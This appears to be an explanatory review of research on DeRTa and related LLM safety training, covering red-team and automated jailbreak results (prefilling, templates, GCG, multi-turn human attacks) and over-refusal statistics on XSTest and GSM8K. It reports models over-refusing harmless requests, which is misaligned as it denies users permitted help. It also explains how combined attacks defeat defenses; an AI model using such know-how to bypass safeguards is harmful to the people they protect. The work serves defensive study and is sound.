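Harmful requests consist mostly of harmless words. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that safety tuning teaches a model to associate those words with refusal too. They call such words refusal triggers. For example, a training request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents can make the model more likely to refuse any question about filing cabinets.

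To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each training request. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that open with a few compliant words before refusing, a method closely related to DeRTa's first part. The share of cleaned-up requests that the model refused rose from 22.2 to 66.9 percent, even though harmless examples carried 80 percent of the weight in training. When the researchers reworded these requests to resemble the training data less, the tuned model refused only 31.7 percent.

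The choice of harmless training data mattered much more than the amount. With about 22,000 general instructions, the tuned model refused 51.2 percent of GSM8K's mathematics problems. With just 248 harmless examples built from the refusal triggers, it refused 1.0 percent. On a hard set of borderline requests, the refusal rate fell from 99.9 to 55.3 percent, which is still very high. The defense also became somewhat weaker, as the success rate of prefilling on one benchmark rose from 18.2 to 25.1 percent. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords, which can misclassify responses, but such errors can't explain a drop from 51 to 1 percent.

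DeRTa's 60,000 helpful examples are also general instructions, chosen independently of the harmful requests. They were evidently enough to protect performance on ordinary tasks, since the GSM8K scores held up, but not enough to prevent refusals of harmless questions that share vocabulary with the harmful data. RTO may make the problem worse because it also trains the model to refuse after harmless words in a harmful reply, giving the model many more chances to link innocent text with refusal.

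*Any-Depth Alignment* found that models trained to recover from harmful openings often refused 10% or more of harmless queries. Its authors were promoting an alternative that needs no such training, but their finding agrees with Xue and colleagues'.

The wording of the refusals also affects how often a model answers safe prompts. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split safe replies into a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the explanation that follows. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safe replies. With both parts, the model answered 39 percent of XSTest's safe prompts. With the explanation alone, it answered 71 percent, and when the explanation named the specific danger in the request, it answered 80 percent. Average compliance on four sets of jailbreak-style prompts was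 about the same with the explanation alone (20 percent) as with both parts (21 percent), but compliance on one set of plainly harmful requests rose from 2 percent with both parts to 6 percent with the explanation alone.

In a further experiment, Kim and Kim tied part of the effect to particular words. When they added the stock refusal only to training replies about requests containing "shoot", the model's compliance with harmless "shoot" questions dropped from 88 to 72 percent. Compliance with harmless questions stayed the same for drugs and stealing and fell only from 82 to 80 percent for killing. But it fell from 60 to 42 percent for money, so the effect was not confined to the chosen word. Repetition seems to be part of the cause, because using 15 different wordings of the refusal did less damage than using one, and even a fixed "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation increased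 over-refusal.

By that account, RTO is close to a worst case, since its only target is a single word. Varying the word might help, though Kim and Kim did not test their idea on RTO. Replacing the stock refusal with an explanation would be harder, because an explanation has to fit the request and RTO needs one target that makes sense after any token of any harmful answer.

Other remedies don't change the form of the refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) divides them into methods that adjust the boundary between refusing and answering during training and methods that intervene in specific parts of a trained model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes a contrastive method of the first kind, which adds a training stage before safety tuning to teach the model to distinguish harmful prompts from ones that only look harmful. In principle, a developer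 could run this stage before DeRTa.

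## What have outside tests and later methods shown?

Few outside groups have tested DeRTa specifically. A team led by the data company Scale AI did so in August 2024, a month after the first version of the DeRTa paper. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues asked experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to break four defended models over several turns of conversation. The team also ran six automated single-turn attacks.

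### The Scale AI test

The red teamers worked through 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Up to three people tried each request independently, each for at most 30 minutes. They used an ordinary chat window and could not see the model's weights or prefill its reply. A human attack counted as a success only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged the response harmful. For the automated attacks, GPT-4o screened the responses first and a human reviewer had to agree.

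Two of the other defenses also work through training. Representation rerouting (RR), better known as circuit breakers, trains a model to produce nonsense when its internal states become harmful. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the internal states to provoke harmful behavior and trains the model to resist. CYGNET, a closed model from Gray Swan AI, uses circuit breaking. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

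| Attack | RR | LAT | DeRTa | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, usually over several turns | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| At least one of six automated attacks | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | not tested |
| Best single automated attack | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 | not tested |

DeRTa did worst in every comparison. The red teamers broke it on 211 of the 240 requests, and a successful attack took them 12.6 minutes on average, less than for any other defense. The results include no undefended model, so they don't show how much DeRTa improved on the model it started from.

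### Why the scores differ from the authors'

Yuan and colleagues had reported an average attack success rate of 9.6 percent for DeRTa on LLaMA3-8B, excluding CodeAttack. One reason for the gap is the number of turns. Each of DeRTa's safety examples contains one request and one reply, and Yuan and colleagues tested only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the model's context also holds earlier requests and answers, which RTO did not cover. Li and colleagues also conclude that training refusal further along a reply does not make a model robust across turns. Across the four models, 92 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn.

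The number of turns can't explain the automated results, however. The six single-turn attacks succeeded against DeRTa 28 percent of the time on average, about three times the authors' figure. (The 68.3 percent in the table is higher because it counts a request as broken if any of the six attacks worked.)

Only two attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN, appear in both studies. PAIR succeeded on 29.6 percent of requests in the Scale AI test, close to the 24 percent that Yuan and colleagues measured on LLaMA3-70B. AutoDAN also succeeded on 29.6 percent of requests in the Scale AI test, but on only one of 50 questions when Yuan and colleagues tested LLaMA3-70B, a difference far too large to be chance.

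The difference in models is one likely cause. Li and colleagues say all four defenses were built on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, whereas the DeRTa team's 8B model started without instruction tuning. The AutoDAN figure comes from a model almost nine times as large. The teams may also have run the attacks with different settings, since Scale AI used HarmBench's defaults. Judging is a less likely cause, because both teams used human judges and neither counted an incomplete answer as a success in its main score. A basic mistake in running DeRTa also seems less likely than usual, since the Scale AI team showed its results to the defenses' developers before publication and thanks Yuan for feedback.

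The ban on prefilling also matters for how to read the human result. It excluded the attack that DeRTa's training most directly addresses.

### A second test, with prefilling

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested prefilling in *HumorReject*. They compared DeRTa with RecAug, circuit breakers and their own method, using DeRTa weights that Yuan supplied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses to 100 harmful requests. The table below gives the percentage judged unsafe, which is 100 minus the safe percentage they report.

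| Attack | Llama3-8B, undefended | Llama3-8B, RecAug | Llama3-8B, DeRTa | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, RecAug | Mistral-7B, DeRTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 59 | 41 | 2 | 99 | 44 | 8 |
| Template | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 92 | 46 |
| Template and prefilling | 98 | 97 | 68 | 96 | 93 | 47 |
| GCG | 12 | 1 | 3 | 96 | 34 | 39 |
| AutoDAN | 13 | 60 | 11 | 78 | 81 | 50 |
| ReNeLLM | 56 | 37 | 14 | 91 | 81 | 70 |
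| CodeAttack | 65 | 21 | 34 | 93 | 92 | 74 |
| CodeChameleon | 56 | 38 | 32 | 53 | 30 | 27 |

The template attack wraps the request in a fixed, handwritten prompt, and GCG adds an optimized string of characters to the request. The last three attacks disguise the request, for example as code.

The prefilling row is the best independent evidence for DeRTa. With DeRTa, prefilling almost stopped working on both models, while RecAug was much less effective against it. But on Llama3-8B, the template alone never succeeded and prefilling alone succeeded only twice in 100 attempts, while together they succeeded 68 times. Testing attacks separately can therefore make a defense look much stronger than it is.

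DeRTa had a large advantage over RecAug on CodeAttack in the original paper's tests, but here it has an advantage only on Mistral-7B. On Llama3-8B, RecAug does better, though a 13-point difference on 100 questions is barely distinguishable from chance.

Wu and colleagues also confirmed that DeRTa increases over-refusal. With DeRTa, Llama3-8B failed to comply with 27.6 percent of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4.8 percent for the undefended model. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 74.4 percent with DeRTa and 2.8 percent without it. On MMLU, DeRTa made little difference to Llama3-8B, but the DeRTa version of Mistral-7B scored ten points below the undefended model. Part of that gap may come from a difference in starting models. If Yuan's weights were those from the DeRTa paper, they were trained from the base Mistral model, while the undefended model was Mistral's own instruction-tuned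 version.

### Stopping after hundreds of tokens

Wu and colleagues prefilled a short, agreeable opening. *Any-Depth Alignment* used much longer prefills, taken from harmful answers written by a GPT model that had been fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. Each test prefilled the first part of an answer, let the model under test continue for 50 tokens, and searched those tokens for refusal phrases.

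Ordinary safety-tuned models almost never refused after a long prefill. Even Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. Models trained with RecAug refused about 40 percent of the time after 500 tokens, and the Gemma-2-9B version refused 47 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The comparison did not include DeRTa.

RecAug's training prefixes stop at 100 tokens, so a 500-token prefill is five times as long as the longest prefix it trained on. RTO trains the switch to refusal through the whole harmful reply, so DeRTa may hold up better at that depth, but these experiments don't test it. Because of the 50-token window, a low score can reflect slow stopping as well as an inability to stop. For example, a model that samples its words and has a 1 percent chance of refusing at each token would refuse within 50 tokens about 40 percent of the time, and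 within 500 tokens more than 99 percent of the time. By the time it refuses, though, it may have written a good deal of harmful text.

*Any-Depth Alignment* also uses the model's internal states in a defense that doesn't change the weights. It runs a linear probe on those states at intervals during generation and stops the reply if the probe detects harm. This kept the refusal rate near 100 percent for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The paper reported very little over-refusal, but a later comparison on newer models found that over-refusal varies widely.

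That comparison comes from *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026). They found that on XSTest's safe prompts, the probe raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate only from 7.6 to 8.4 percent, but raised Gemma-4-E4B's from 12.0 to 60.4 percent.

Yang and colleagues also measured how a model's internal states change during a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which relates internal states to words in the model's vocabulary, to track a refusal signal tied to words such as "sorry" and "cannot" and a harmfulness signal tied to words such as "illegal" and "harmful". Both weakened as the prefill grew. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above that level. This supports the view that models continue after such a prefill more because they lack a habit of stopping than because they lack information.

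Their defense, J-Anchor, restores the refusal signal while the model runs. It measures both signals just before the reply begins and sets a target for each direction i that represents refusal:

targetᵢ = ρ × max(refusalᵢ, harmfulness)

Here ρ is a strength setting, 2 or 3 depending on the model. If the refusal signal is 1, the harmfulness signal is 2 and ρ is 3, the target is 6. When a prefill lowers the refusal signal to 0, J-Anchor adds the missing 6. It skips requests for which both signals start low, which helps limit over-refusal. J-Anchor and RTO both push the model towards words like "sorry" throughout a harmful reply, but RTO builds the push into the weights.

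With 500-token prefills, attack success on three models fell from between 83 and 94 percent to at most 2.5 percent. On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, attacks still succeeded 11.5 percent of the time on one benchmark. XSTest refusals rose by four points on Gemma-4-E4B and hardly at all on two others. Yang and colleagues neither test nor cite DeRTa. They also tried pushes in random directions, which were much less effective on three models. On Gemma-4-E4B, however, random pushes also cut attack success to 0.3 percent, so part of the effect there may come from disrupting the text rather than from restoring refusal.

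Both of these defenses work only if the operator keeps them on, and anyone running the model themselves can leave them out. Training methods such as DeRTa have an advantage for open-weight models because they build the protection into the weights, although further fine-tuning could remove it.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, change the weights, but without training on harmful openings. They start from the premise that blocking a single direction in a model's internal states is often enough to disable refusal. They find such a direction, block it, and train the model to refuse without it. They repeat this ten times, each time blocking all the directions found so far, so that the finished model has several independent ways to refuse.

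Six types of jailbreak prompt then succeeded only 1.6 percent of the time on average across five models. Prefilling was harder to stop. Prefills of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, down from 49.6 percent. Three models stayed at or below 5.5 percent, but Llama3-8B complied at least 83.5 percent of the time, even though it had the lowest average success rate of the five against jailbreak prompts, at 0.5 percent. Having backup routes to refusal evidently doesn't ensure that a model will use any of them once a reply has begun. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may still need training aimed at prefilling. DeRTa provides such training, but they neither test nor cite it.

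### Later training methods

DOOR (dual-objective optimization for refusal) is the closest of the later methods to DeRTa. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, cite DeRTa and describe it but do not test it. Their loss for a request q, safe reply r and harmful reply h is, in simplified form,

L = − log P(r | q, h₁, …, hₖ) − (2/β) log σ( −β log[ P(h | q) / P_ref(h | q) ] )

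The first term in DOOR's loss is essentially DeRTa's harmful-prefix loss. The second replaces RTO and trains the model to unlearn the harmful reply by making it less likely than it was under a frozen copy of the model. This lowers the probability of harmful tokens directly but provides no target word to replace them, whereas RTO raises the probability of "sorry" and lowers that of harmful tokens only as a side effect.

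The unlearning term weakens as the harmful reply becomes less likely. With β at 0.5, the value the researchers used, the term falls to about 18 percent of its initial strength once the reply is a hundredth as likely as before. This keeps training stable, since training against harmful text without such a limit can damage the model's other abilities.

A weighted version, W-DOOR, also gives some tokens of the safe reply more influence. The weight of a token is

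wₜ = ( P*(rₜ) / P_ref(rₜ) )^(1/τ)

where P* is the probability under a model already tuned for safety with DPO, and τ is 5. A token that this model considers 32 times as likely as the frozen copy does gets a weight of 2. In practice the extra weight often falls on words such as "cannot" that turn a reply towards refusal. RTO concentrates on the turning point too, but it fixes the word in advance and trains it at every position.

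On Llama-3-8B, prefills of at most 25 tokens succeeded 54.7 percent of the time before training. Training with harmful prefixes (RecAug) lowered this to 7.1 percent, adding unlearning (DOOR) lowered it to 5.5 percent, and adding weighting as well (W-DOOR) lowered it to 3.4 percent, so most of the gain came from the harmful prefixes.

RecAug and W-DOOR had less effect on multi-turn attacks, whose success rate on the same model fell from 52.1 percent to 51.1 percent with RecAug and 44.7 percent with W-DOOR. This supports attributing the Scale AI result to the use of multiple turns, because a model can learn to stop after a harmful opening and remain almost as vulnerable in conversation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a lack of multi-turn training data. They also call resistance to prefilling a reliable indicator of overall robustness, since the methods they compared ranked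 similarly across attacks, but Coalson and Hong's Llama3-8B is a clear exception.

They suspect that some randomly cut prefixes contain nothing harmful, so the model learns to refuse after innocent text. RTO shares this problem. They also found that refusals on XSTest did not increase over ten epochs and often declined, even as resistance to prefilling improved. DeRTa's main runs lasted two epochs, so longer training might reduce its over-refusal, but the two methods differ enough that this would need a direct test.

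*Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) applies repeated safety checks to step-by-step reasoning. Its method, R2D, trains a model to predict a token after each step that marks whether the response so far is safe. Like DeRTa, R2D checks throughout the response, but it does so once per step instead of at every token. R2D also gives the model explicit practice at judging steps both safe and unsafe, while RTO trains only one answer, "sorry".

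The main reported result is that DeRTa improves resistance to jailbreaks on HarmBench without increasing over-refusal. One of the over-refusal measures searches for set phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", so it can miss refusals worded differently. The published examples include jailbreaks that still succeeded.

HumorReject trains models to answer harmful requests with harmless jokes instead of refusal phrases. Wu and colleagues used 200 harmful and 200 ordinary requests, with a preference method that favors the joke over a harmful reply and, for ordinary requests, the normal answer over a joke. A joke can follow on from the preceding text, whereas RTO trains the model to break from it abruptly. In one of their examples, the prefill introduces a tutorial on building a bomb, and the model continues by describing squirrels forming a dance troupe.

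Across the five attacks built around an agreeable opening (the first five rows of the table above), HumorReject averaged 1.2 percent unsafe responses on Llama3-8B and 3.4 percent on Mistral-7B, compared with 16.8 and 38.0 percent for DeRTa. HumorReject also complied with about 94 percent of XSTest's safe prompts on both models. In a separate experiment with identical training, jokes protected better against such openings than direct refusals did, which suggests that the form of the reply matters as well as the training algorithm.

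The setup of the comparison with DeRTa somewhat favors HumorReject because half of the test requests came from AdvBench, which also supplied HumorReject's harmful training requests, and the judge's instructions explicitly allowed humor as a safe response. A safety score also doesn't measure whether a joke is an acceptable reply to someone asking about violence or disease. Wu and colleagues say they chose their training examples to avoid trivializing serious concerns.
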